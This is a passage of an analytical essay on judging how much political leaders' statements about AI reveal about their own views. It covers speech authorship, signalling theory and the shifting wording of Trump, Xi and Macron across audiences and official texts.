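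The order's opening section uses the first person, in phrases such as "my Administration" and "we refuse to stifle this innovation". Executive orders conventionally do this, so it is no evidence that Trump wrote the passage. His refusal on 21 May is much better evidence about him than anything in the text he signed. But he did not name the "aspects" he disliked, and the reason he gave was about the stakes, as was his later line that whoever wins AI wins.

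### Unscripted answers and social media posts

When a leader answers an unexpected question, nobody else has time to write the reply. This makes interviews and press conferences valuable, and psychologists prefer them when they score a leader's language for personality traits. Advisers may still have supplied the argument, as Sacks and the others may have done for Trump's explanation on 21 May.

Many of Trump's social media posts are not his alone, though they look just as spontaneous. During his first campaign, researchers believed that he wrote the tweets sent from an Android phone and staff wrote those sent from an iPhone. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) tests this belief on tweets from his campaign launch in June 2015 to election day in November 2016. The iPhone tweets contained more links and hashtags, while the Android ones were mostly plain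 prose, with many attacks on the media and on policies. Without the links, the two sets differed only slightly. Staff writing from the iPhone had picked up much of Trump's idiom, including his nicknames for opponents. The paper calls the device a "noisy proxy for authorship", and the staff's imitation would also mislead anyone who judged a post by its tone.

In his second term Trump posts on his own network, Truth Social. beSpacific's *The Late-Night Truth Social Storms That Offer a Window* carries an extract from a Wall Street Journal investigation that counted at least 8,800 posts, nearly 160 of them on one December evening. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the Journal's account, his executive assistant, Natalie Harp, prints out possible posts, many copied from other people's accounts, and publishes those he approves, while he writes some others. Raw Story adds that Harp does not usually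 show the drafts to senior staff first, so a post goes through fewer hands than a speech or an order.

The Journal's sources said Trump personally approves everything. Yet when one post brought accusations of racism, an official said a staff member had made it "erroneously", according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Mouthpiece Leaps to Defend Trump Over Racist Post*. Officials have an interest in crediting the president with a popular post and blaming an aide for an embarrassing one, so neither statement settles who wrote a particular message. A post about AI is stronger evidence of his attitude to risk if he is known to have typed or dictated it.

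### How a Politburo study session produces a text

Some of the Chinese leader's main statements on AI are speeches at Politburo study sessions, which the Communist Party has held regularly since 2002. At each session, the party's top leaders hear an expert on one subject, and then the general secretary speaks.

The best description of the preparation dates from the period of Xi Jinping's predecessor, Hu Jintao. Tanaka (2007), in *党中央政治局集団学習会の内幕* ("Inside the Politburo's group study sessions"), summarises a report in the Chinese magazine *Xiaokang*. The party's General Office runs the process, and its Central Policy Research Office chooses the topics. The relevant ministries assemble a team, pick the lecturers and write the lecture, usually over about three months. Sometimes more than one team prepares a lecture and the organisers choose the better one. Both party offices must approve the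 final text, and the person who reads it out may not have written it.

The lecturer therefore speaks partly for the institutions that prepared the session. In *Where 'top student' has a new meaning*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, Wu, Jiang and Li (2011) say that the scholars' views influence national policy "to some degree". An invited professor may well change what the leaders think, but the party reads the lecture before the leaders hear it.

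According to Tanaka (2014), in *党中央政治局集団学習の概要* ("An outline of the Politburo's group study"), a session usually lasted 120 minutes, with two 40-minute lectures and 30 minutes of discussion. That left about ten minutes for the general secretary to sum up.

The session on AI of 25 April 2025 had a single lecturer, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which may have left Xi more time to speak. Most of what the public knows about the session comes from the state news agency Xinhua's readout, an official summary published in place of a transcript. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) prints the readout in Chinese and English. One sentence reports that Zheng gave a presentation and made recommendations, and another that the Politburo listened and held a discussion. Six paragraphs then summarise Xi's speech. They contain no direct quotations, only paraphrases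 with phrases such as "Xi Jinping pointed out".

The readout omits Zheng's recommendations, so nobody can check which of Xi's points repeated them. The party also doesn't say who drafted the speech. Its six paragraphs on chips, data, taxes, education, safety and diplomacy suggest a prepared text rather than a personal reaction to what he had just heard.

The choice of lecturer is also evidence, though mostly about the organisers. In Webster and Loke's *Forum*, a collection of comments by China specialists, Helen Toner of Georgetown University described Zheng as an "old-school" researcher in computer vision and pattern recognition. She took his selection as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in recent advances such as large language models. That inference is reasonable for the leadership as a group, but it would be weaker for Xi himself unless he picked the topic or the speaker.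 General secretaries sometimes pick the topic.

### London and Moscow

Outsiders know less about who drafts British and Russian statements on AI. In Britain, speechwriters and political advisers in the prime minister's office draft the main speeches, and government departments supply facts and check promises. Officials also prepare a thick folder of briefings before each weekly question time in Parliament, even though the answers sound spontaneous. In Russia, the president's staff, called the presidential administration, includes a speechwriting department. It probably handles Putin's formal addresses to AI conferences, but it probably didn't draft his quick reply to the young scientist in Novosibirsk.

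Without better evidence, an observer should treat a formal speech in either country as staff work that the leader accepted.

### Does approval make the words his own?

A natural objection is that authorship hardly matters, because leaders choose their writers, the writers know what the leaders want, and nothing goes out without approval. *Influencing the Influencers* (2021) takes this position on Trump's tweets. It acknowledges that staff wrote some of them, but treats every tweet as an accurate reflection of his wishes because he cared so much about his Twitter audience.

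A government or an investor trying to predict policy can often ignore who wrote a text, because an approved text commits the administration either way. Someone studying the leader's character needs to know who wrote it, because approval shows only what the leader will accept, and he might have accepted a bolder or more timid draft just as readily.

A warning about AI is usually stronger evidence of a leader's attitude to risk when the leader raises it unprompted than when the leader approves a speech containing it, because people accept many sentences that they would never think of saying. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the difference in likelihood ratios. Suppose a risk-averse leader would approve the speech 90 per cent of the time and a risk-seeking leader 60 per cent of the time, since such warnings are respectable and have few drawbacks. The approved speech is then only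 1.5 times as probable from the risk-averse leader. If the risk-averse leader would raise the same warning unprompted 30 per cent of the time and the risk-seeking leader 5 per cent, the unprompted warning is six times as probable from the risk-averse leader.

A leader's choice of writers is itself evidence of the leader's attitude to risk, but leaders hire people for loyalty, skill and political balance as well as for their opinions. Many of the people who write executive orders are career officials the president has never met.

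A refusal can reveal more than an approval, because a president who signs most of what reaches him has a particular reason when he doesn't. Trump's rejection of the May draft is an example. The 200 or more unissued orders in Rudalevige's sample would be less useful, unless the files show that the president stopped them rather than someone below him.

### A scale of authorship

The scale below runs from the words most likely to be a leader's own to those least likely to be.

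| Grade | Kind of text | Example | Moves it up | Moves it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private remark | Biden's question at the ChatGPT demonstration | A recording or a note made at the time | An aide recalls it later, for publication |
| 2 | Unscripted public answer | Trump's reason for postponing the order | The leader raises the subject unasked | He repeats a slogan or a briefing |
| 3 | Public text the leader writes or dictates | Reagan's handwritten radio drafts | He resisted advice to change it | Aides revised it heavily |
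| 4 | Staff speech that the leader delivers | A president's prepared address | Drafts show his own changes | He never returns to the theme |
| 5 | Staff post that the leader approves | A Truth Social post from Harp's printouts | He rewrote it | It copies another account, or officials disown it |
| 6 | Official summary of a speech | Xinhua's readout of April 2025 | The party later publishes the full speech | Other speakers' points may be mixed in |
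| 7 | Agency text that the leader signs | Executive Order 14409 | Records tie him to a particular clause | The order is routine |

The order of neighbouring grades can easily reverse. For example, a speech that a president rewrote overnight is more his own than an answer he memorised from a briefing. It is also better to grade each sentence than the whole document, since a leader may have added only one line to a speech.

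Both American orders start at grade 7. Biden's rises to about the level of a staff speech because he gave it a long review and evidently engaged with the whole text. In Executive Order 14409, only the parts that changed after Trump's refusal rise, such as the shorter period of early access, and only if the changes were his and not a compromise between his staff and the companies. Trump's explanation to reporters stays at grade 2, marked down slightly because he had just been listening to Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg.

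## Asking whom the words were meant for

A leader who chooses his own words may still choose them for their effect on the audience. Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and Trump also spoke about it at the United Nations. His audiences included foreign delegates, American voters and Xi, so an observer can check which of his words changed from one audience to another. To interpret those changes, the observer needs a theory of when to believe what a politician says.

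### When a free message can still inform

Most of what leaders say about AI requires no sacrifice from them. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) explains that one school of thought tells observers to ignore such statements, because an act that requires no sacrifice is as easy for someone with bad intentions as for someone with good ones. If both would say the same thing, the likelihood ratio is 1, and hearing it should not change anyone's mind about the speaker's intentions.

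That advice is too strict when the speaker and the listener want nearly the same thing. Indicating left takes a driver almost no effort, but other drivers can rely on the signal because he doesn't want a collision either. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such an effortless message can convey when interests only partly agree.

Their model fits a leader who knows how dangerous AI is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and describes the danger to a listener, who then decides how cautious to be. Before he speaks, she thinks every level of danger is equally likely. She wants her caution to match the true level, but the leader wants it to be lower than that by an amount b, perhaps because he is worried about investment. Both of them know b, and each one's loss grows with the square of the distance between her caution and the level that person wants.

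The leader cannot credibly name an exact figure, because he would always be tempted to shade it downwards. He can only sort the danger into a few broad grades, and the most he can use is the largest whole number N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

He can use three grades if b is 0.05 and two if b is 0.1. Once b reaches 0.25, he has only one grade left, so his words convey nothing.

When b = 0.1, the two grades cover very unequal ranges. He calls the danger "low" when it is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above. To see why the cutoff is 0.7, suppose the danger is exactly that. He then wants her caution to be 0.6. She settles on the middle of whichever range he names, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". Both are 0.25 away from what he wants, so he has no reason to prefer either word.

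When listeners know that a leader likes to play danger down, they learn little from his reassurances but a lot from his warnings. Real listeners seldom know b, and a president speaking in public has many listeners, with a different b for each. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a second audience can make a speaker more honest, because a lie that helps him with one audience may hurt him with the other. A second audience can also stop him from telling either of them anything useful.

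### Sinking costs and tying hands

A signal is more convincing if a liar would lose by sending it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader gains 10 if a rival government believes he takes AI accidents seriously. He loses nothing by saying so, so a sincere leader and an insincere one would both say it. If he invites foreign inspectors into the country's AI laboratories, however, a sincere leader loses 4 in revealed secrets, while an insincere one loses 15 because the inspectors would also discover that he never funded safety work. The sincere leader comes out 6 ahead and the insincere one 5 behind, so only the sincere one sends the invitation.

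If each leader lost 4 from the visit, both would invite the inspectors and the rival would learn nothing from the invitation. A signal is informative only if the insincere leader loses more by sending it or has less to gain.

In a 1997 article, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a leader can incur costs. A leader who *sinks costs* spends money in advance, for instance by mobilising troops, and cannot recover it whatever he does next. A leader who *ties his hands* arranges to incur a cost later, but only if he goes back on his word. Audience costs are of this second kind.

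The difference matters when a leader is tempted to break his promise. Suppose he could gain 5 by breaking it. A sunk cost of 8 doesn't restrain him, because keeping the promise won't bring it back. An audience cost of 8 does, because breaking the promise would leave him 3 worse off. So if a leader has tied his hands, keeping his promise may not reflect his character, because he may be afraid of the voters. His earlier decision to tie his hands is better evidence of what he wanted.

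In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. He acknowledged that the logic ruling out bluffing does not hold in every real case.

Other scholars doubt that audience costs matter much in practice, because leaders speak vaguely to keep a way out. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, 2011) argues that leaders think it unwise to make a threat they can't back out of, and that the public cares more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matches what the leader said before. The historian Marc Trachtenberg (2012) looked for audience costs in a series of great-power crises and found little sign that they had decided the outcome. Michael Tomz (2007) did find in survey experiments that people think worse of a president who makes a threat and backs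 down than of one who makes no threat. But his respondents read about a clear threat, the kind real leaders try to avoid.

Yarhi-Milo leaves audience costs out of her tests because scholars usually consider them relevant to crises. Leaders seldom talk about AI during a crisis, so an observer should start by assuming that their remarks about it carry no audience costs, then look for a specific promise that would create them.

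### How governments read one another

Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, tested whether words or actions did more to change an American administration's views. They studied the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin and East Germany built the Wall. They digitised more than 18,000 declassified documents recording public and private Soviet statements and the White House's assessments of how firmly Moscow would hold its position. They then used statistical learning, in which a program finds patterns in text, to estimate how much each kind of signal changed those assessments.

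Material actions influenced policymakers more than statements did. Private statements had a larger effect than public ones, from which it was harder to extract a consistent message. This is hard to reconcile with the theory of audience costs, which implies that a public statement should be more convincing because the speaker will be punished for abandoning it. Katagiri and Min attribute the result to the amount of information that reaches policymakers. Officials who have to pick a few real signals out of many speeches notice troop movements, and a private message at least has a definite sender, recipient and purpose.

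Yarhi-Milo asked which evidence people use to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. She read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. Her cases were British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She compared three explanations. Observers might rely on the adversary's military strength, or on its actions that require sacrifice, such as withdrawing from a foreign war. Or they might pay attention selectively, according to their own beliefs and the habits of the organisation they work for.

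Selective attention fitted the cases best. According to this explanation, political leaders are drawn to vivid evidence, especially their own impressions from meeting the other side, even when the other side gave up nothing to provide it. Intelligence services concentrate on weapons because they spend most of their effort counting them. Prior beliefs also matter, since a leader who already distrusts an adversary can dismiss even a concession that required real sacrifice as a trick, or attribute it to the adversary's economic troubles.

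The two studies seem to disagree about whether costly actions impress leaders, perhaps partly because Katagiri and Min measured the White House as a whole during a single crisis, while Yarhi-Milo separated politicians from intelligence officers and looked at judgements formed over years. Neither study shows that the observers judged correctly. Yarhi-Milo says she did not try to show this, because it would require knowing what the adversary's leaders intended.

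Both are warnings for anyone who reads leaders' remarks about AI. A speech to the UN is noisy evidence, and an onlooker will probably remember two presidents embracing in front of cameras better than the text of their agreement.

### Trump at the United Nations

Trump addressed the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. Less than an hour earlier, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called for "responsible pacing of AI", according to the Associated Press article *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026). President Lula of Brazil had asked for regulation of AI and the big technology companies. Trump told the Assembly that the United States would have nothing to do with what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology.

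He made the competition with China sound almost won. "We're leading now over China by a lot and everyone else," he said, according to Reuters' *Trump at UN* (2026). Stan, citing Fox News, reports a new version of the line he had used in Ireland: "whoever wins super intelligence wins". He also repeated his view that warnings about AI safety are a hoax, and mocked people who say "that robots are going to attack us".

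Trump's new name for AI was "super intelligence". He said that American government documents would use it from then on, because the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that he had been asking his followers on Truth Social to vote on a replacement, and that "superior intelligence" won at least one poll. Researchers already use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses human abilities, and it was unclear whether Trump meant this. If he did not, the name is not evidence that he expects such systems soon. According to Borenstein, the world leaders who spoke after him kept saying "artificial intelligence".

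The speech also left Trump room to change course. He said of AI, "It's actually amazing, but we have to be careful." Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he promised to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice and to lead "safely and responsibly". He said that the country would encourage the technology and "not rein it in", but Reuters also reports him saying that law enforcement agencies would rein in the sector if needed. After these statements, he can allow almost anything or prosecute an AI company next month without contradicting himself, which is the vagueness that Snyder and Borghard describe. His firmest commitment was to reject *global* control, which left him free to make an agreement with a single country, as he did with China three days later.

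He was speaking to Americans as much as to the delegates. Walker mentions protests over data centres, fears about jobs, and advisers who had warned him that public distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the November elections. His enthusiasm is a little more informative than talk that carries no risk, because he had reason to think it might lose votes. But investors and the companies that build AI welcomed it, so considering only the voters would overstate how much the speech hurt him politically.

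### One agreement in two vocabularies

Trump and Xi had first discussed AI that year in May, when Trump visited Beijing. There is little public record of what they said. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman's answer to a question on 19 May. He said that the two men had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments would hold talks about it, but he quoted neither of them. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington, in the first such dialogue since Trump returned to office.

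Xi arrived in Washington the day after Trump's speech. In his opening remarks at the White House on 24 September, he said that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and to keep its development "always under human control". ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes the whole sentence, which ends by referring to the well-being of the people.

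Trump's remarks that day were friendlier to China than his UN speech. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), he said that security, technology and AI were on the agenda and that much was possible "if we focus on our common interests". Earlier in the day he had posted online that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. On its own the phrase could also describe a freeze on AI progress, but everything else he said that week makes this unlikely. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) quotes him telling reporters over tea with Xi on 25 September that they had "made great strides", but he was talking about the visit as a whole.

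The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the results late that night, and China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own account on 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both side by side.

| Point | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
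| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

The passages match so closely that officials probably negotiated a common text, into which each government put its own name for the technology. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither the State Council's corresponding passage nor *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), the state news agency's bulletin on the agreement, used the term. Either the Chinese had agreed only to let the Americans use it, or they had accepted it out of politeness and then ignored it. Someone who read only the American account would have thought that Xi had adopted a term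 his government was avoiding.

So far, the incident channel has required little of either government, so it is weak evidence that they worry about accidents. Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained what kind of incident would be serious enough, or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Using the channel would be stronger evidence than creating it, because a government that reported an accident in one of its own laboratories would be giving a rival embarrassing and possibly useful information. A government that cared little about accidents would be less willing to do so.

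The channel also shows little about Trump himself. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had worked on it with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, and Trump may only have approved the result.

### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Trump told the American broadcaster NBC afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and agreed that it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails". He admitted that they had not defined the term. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the source of this account, converts sums into yen and may have been translated from Japanese, so the phrase is worth checking against NBC's recording.

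On the same day, Trump told the APEC meeting that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi again said AI must remain under human control and called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety. Trump's two statements are compatible if the guardrails are weak enough, but nobody can tell how weak they are without a definition.

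The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is a minister's summary of a private conversation, so it is weaker evidence of either man's words than a recording would be. Xi also conceded little, because he had already agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and "involved" is a looser word than "control".

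*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two men holding hands and briefly hugging. Trump praised their "very special relationship", while Xi said they had to "manage differences". The disputes over chips remained unresolved, and they are a better test of how far the two governments trust each other.

### Which words changed with the listeners

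| Theme | UN, 22 September | Washington, 24–26 September | Shenzhen, 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump on rules | Rejects global control | Keep AI "exactly where it is" | Opposes strong regulation |
| Trump on China | America leads "by a lot" | "Common interests" | A strong interest shared with Xi |
| Trump on danger | A hoax, but "we have to be careful" | Agrees to a channel for incidents | "Minimum guardrails" |
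| Trump's name for AI | Super intelligence | Super intelligence, in the fact sheet | Super intelligence |
| Xi on control | Not present | "Always under human control" | Must remain under human control |

Trump's talk of rivalry changed most with his audience. He boasted to the UN about America's lead and to reporters in Ireland about the prize for winning, but in his reported remarks beside Xi in Washington he spoke of what the two countries had in common. Good manners would explain the change whether or not he sees AI as a race, so it is no evidence that he had changed his mind. He may also talk of victory only because it pleases his supporters.

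His opposition to regulation hardly changed with his audience. He expressed it to delegates who had just heard Guterres ask for more oversight, and again at a summit whose host was asking for coordination on safety. Statements that stay the same are better evidence of what a leader thinks, because a speaker who only wanted to please would have dropped them in front of listeners who disliked them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a true opponent of regulation would say so to a hall of investors 95 per cent of the time, and to a host who wants rules 60 per cent of the time. A leader with no opinion, who tells people what they like to hear, would do so 90 and 10 per cent of the time. The true opponent is only about 1.06 times as likely as the other leader to say it to the investors, so hearing it there is weak evidence of sincerity. He is 6 times as likely to say it to the host, so hearing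 it there would take an observer from even odds to about 86 per cent confidence that the speaker is sincere.

The comparison is harder to make in practice, because journalists report every speech to every audience. Trump knew that American companies and voters would hear what he said in Shenzhen, so he may have been addressing the same people there as at home. A leader's words can also stay the same because they are scripted. Xi used his phrase about human control in both Washington and Shenzhen, but both were diplomatic occasions with Trump present, and a party office may have supplied the phrase for both. China also has an interest in shared limits as long as it trails the United States, so an American who distrusts Xi could dismiss the phrase as a way to slow America down.

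Even if Trump sincerely dislikes regulation, that does not show that he likes risk, because his dislike may rest entirely on his beliefs about the odds and the stakes. His remarks about being careful and having minimum guardrails may reveal more. By the logic of Crawford and Sobel's model, a concession from a leader who usually plays down danger deserves more weight than another reassurance. The remarks suggest that he sees at least some danger. But they are weak evidence too, because they are brief and vague and would have pleased both Xi and the many Americans who distrust AI.

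### Macron in three days

Comparing what a leader says to different audiences works best when the statements are close together in time. In February 2025 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted an international AI summit in Paris. The evening before it opened, he told French television viewers that investors would put €109 billion into AI in France, and compared the sum to Stargate, a giant American data-centre project. The next day he promised business and technology leaders that Europe would simplify its rules. A day later, at the closing session, he argued in front of foreign governments that AI needed rules in order to progress.

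His emphasis on rules shifted within about 24 hours, probably too quickly to reflect a change in his beliefs about the danger. The two positions are compatible, since a government can simplify some rules and keep others, but each audience heard the one it was more likely to welcome.

At the UN in September 2026, Macron urged leaders to "act now to protect our children and our young people", as Borenstein reports. He had also campaigned in France to keep children under 15 off social media, against the wishes of powerful companies, so the theme does not seem to be meant only for foreign listeners. His concern for children is therefore better supported than his position on rules, but it is about a harm he considers likely and is weak evidence of which gambles he would accept.

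## Tracking changes in official wording: Xi Jinping on AI

Observers read Chinese Communist Party texts by comparing each one with earlier texts. Drafters reuse set phrases for years, so a repeated phrase shows little about what anyone currently thinks. When a phrase appears, disappears or moves up the page, someone has decided to change it, and observers can ask why. Officials notice these changes too, because new wording may mean a new policy.

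Lower officials then build on the phrases. In 2021, for example, the industry ministry issued guidance on blockchain that quoted a 2019 study session, according to an anonymous writer in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018) cites the scholar Yiyi Lu, who wrote that the sessions also send signals to lower officials, forge agreement among the leaders and improve their image. A general secretary could want any of these effects without holding a strong personal view of the subject.

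### Two sessions, six and a half years apart

Under Xi Jinping, the Politburo has held a study session roughly every six weeks, according to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. By April 2025, only two of these sessions had been about AI. The table compares their readouts, using DigiChina's translation for 2018 and CSIS's for 2025.

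| Theme | 31 October 2018 | 25 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the session | Status and trends of AI development | AI development *and supervision* |
| Development | "Healthy development", with long lists of uses | "Healthy and orderly development", with applications in the headline |
| Self-reliance | Core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" | Self-reliance in the headline |
| Chips | Not named | "High-end chips and basic software" |
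| Safety | "Potential risks"; AI must be "secure, reliable, and controllable" | "Unprecedented risks and challenges"; the same three adjectives; monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Law | "Establish and improve" laws and ethics | "Hasten to formulate and improve" them |
| International cooperation | None; AI helps China compete | A closing paragraph on poorer countries and shared standards |

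The mention of chips is the easiest change to explain. In 2018, drafters covered China's weakness in chips with the phrase "critical and core technologies". That weakness became urgent after the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022.

Two points from 2018 are also missing from the 2025 readout. Xi had wanted scientists to "bravely charge into the 'no man's land'" at the frontier of AI, and had wanted AI used more in public security. ChinaTalk's writer thinks the new emphasis on applications favours spreading existing technologies over inventing new ones. The loss of "bravely" is weak evidence that Xi has become more cautious about risk, because the word referred to basic research, where failure usually means only a wasted grant.

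Safety was more prominent in the summary of Xi's 2025 speech than in the summary of his 2018 speech. By a rough count of the English translations, risk, law and ethics took up about 75 of the 1,000 words in 2018 (under 8 per cent) and about 65 of 540 in 2025 (about 12 per cent). In 2018 these sentences came near the end of a long paragraph on public services, while in 2025 they had their own paragraph. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, call a whole paragraph on safety unusual for a document at this level.

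### Changes that translators made

The Chinese texts from 2018 and 2025 both use the word *安全* (*anquan*), which covers both national security and the safety of the technology itself. DigiChina's 2018 translation has "secure, reliable, and controllable", while most translations of the 2025 readout have "safe" or "safety" instead of "secure". Someone who compares only the English versions will therefore find an apparent shift from security to safety that is not in the Chinese.

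"Controllable" is ambiguous in Chinese too. In the 2025 readout, it means "not dependent on foreigners" when it describes chips and software. When it describes AI in the paragraph on risk, it could mean that users can control the technology, that the party can censor it, or both.

CSET's translation also lacks a sentence about China's "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and core technologies. CSIS prints the sentence in Chinese and English, and it also appears in the official English version, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). A reader who saw only CSET's text might conclude that the leadership had stopped admitting that China was behind.

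"Unprecedented", the word that drew the most comment, translates two Chinese expressions. The opportunities are *前所未有* (*qiansuo weiyou*), meaning they have never existed before, and the risks are *前所未遇* (*qiansuo weiyu*), meaning nobody has met them before. CSIS and CSET use "unprecedented" for both, while Xinhua's English version has "risks and challenges not seen before". The Chinese wording conveys that the risks are new, which does not imply that they are large.

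### Did Xi change his mind?

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, called the 2025 readout Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date" and wrote of an "apparent shift". Toner was struck by how little had changed. She pointed out that the readout did not mention large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Wagner and Zhou took a middle position, agreeing that the leadership had not called AI risks "unprecedented" before but concluding that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's approach.

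Singer disagrees with Wagner and Zhou partly because they compared the readout with different things. Singer compared it with Xi's own earlier statements. Wagner and Zhou also looked at documents from further down the system, and found similar mechanisms for monitoring and response in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in a national emergency plan revised two months before the session. The call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response was therefore new for Xi but not for the Chinese state. This suggests that ideas already circulating among officials had reached the top leadership, which is better evidence of a change in the system's priorities than of a change in Xi's own views.

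A third possibility is that the new language came from the invited expert. ChinaTalk's writer points out that both men who have lectured the Politburo on AI have spoken publicly about its dangers. Gao Wen, the lecturer in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper on countermeasures to the security risks of AGI, and Zheng Nanning, the lecturer in 2025, has called AI a double-edged sword. But if the language came from the lecturers, the readouts from both sessions should have expressed worry. This argument is not decisive, because Gao may have become concerned only after 2018. The same writer says that organisers choose experts to deliver what Xi expects. If so, the choice of lecturer results from the leadership's priorities and can't separately explain them.

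The later use of these phrases supports the explanation based on priorities. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published three months after the session, opens by calling AI an "international public good" that brings "unprecedented development opportunities". Both phrases come from the April readout. A professor's passing remark would probably not have become state policy so quickly.

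Singer traced Xi's phrase about a public good to a 2024 statement from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Venice, and saw it as a sign that ideas about AI safety were spreading. ChinaTalk's writer agrees that the phrase may have come from there but thinks its meaning changed. The scientists had called AI *safety* a *global* public good, whereas Xi was talking about the benefits of AI itself and used the word *international*, which allows China to offer better terms to some countries than to others. Xinhua's English version translated the word as "global", which hid the difference.

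### From the 2023 initiative to "loss of control"

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles for all countries, at a forum in Beijing in October 2023. The initiative asked developers to ensure that AI always stays under human control. When Xi said the same thing beside Trump in Washington and Shenzhen in 2026, he was repeating wording that the Chinese state had used for three years.

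Xi speaks of the initiative as his own. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, his first appearance there in person, he said that "since I proposed" it, China had won a UN resolution on helping countries to develop AI skills and had called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which now existed. The official English text is *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). The speech is better evidence than either study session because it is public in full. On the scale of authorship, it counts as a staff speech that the leader delivered, two grades above an official summary.

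Safety was the second of Xi's four points in Shanghai, whereas in the 2025 readout it came in the fifth of six paragraphs. He repeated the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and near the end he said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, says this is the first time he is known to have mentioned loss of control specifically in relation to AI. He had raised the idea in January at a study session on future technologies in general.

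The Chinese original, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), differs from the English in two relevant places. In the Chinese, Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against loss of control, which is a more definite claim about risk than the English contains. Earlier in the speech, the English has China "laying great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", while the Chinese has China giving development and safety equal weight.

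China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a summary of the speech the same day. The summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps "always under human control" but leaves out the full text's sentence on forestalling loss of control, which was the newest thing Xi said about risk. The records of the 2018 and 2025 sessions are also summaries, so the lack of a warning in them is weak evidence that Xi gave none.

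Arcesati thinks Xi may not have been thinking of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. She finds a hint of it in his phrase "inherent and secondary risks", since an inherent risk could be a flaw in a model's design. But an essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal had described human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power.

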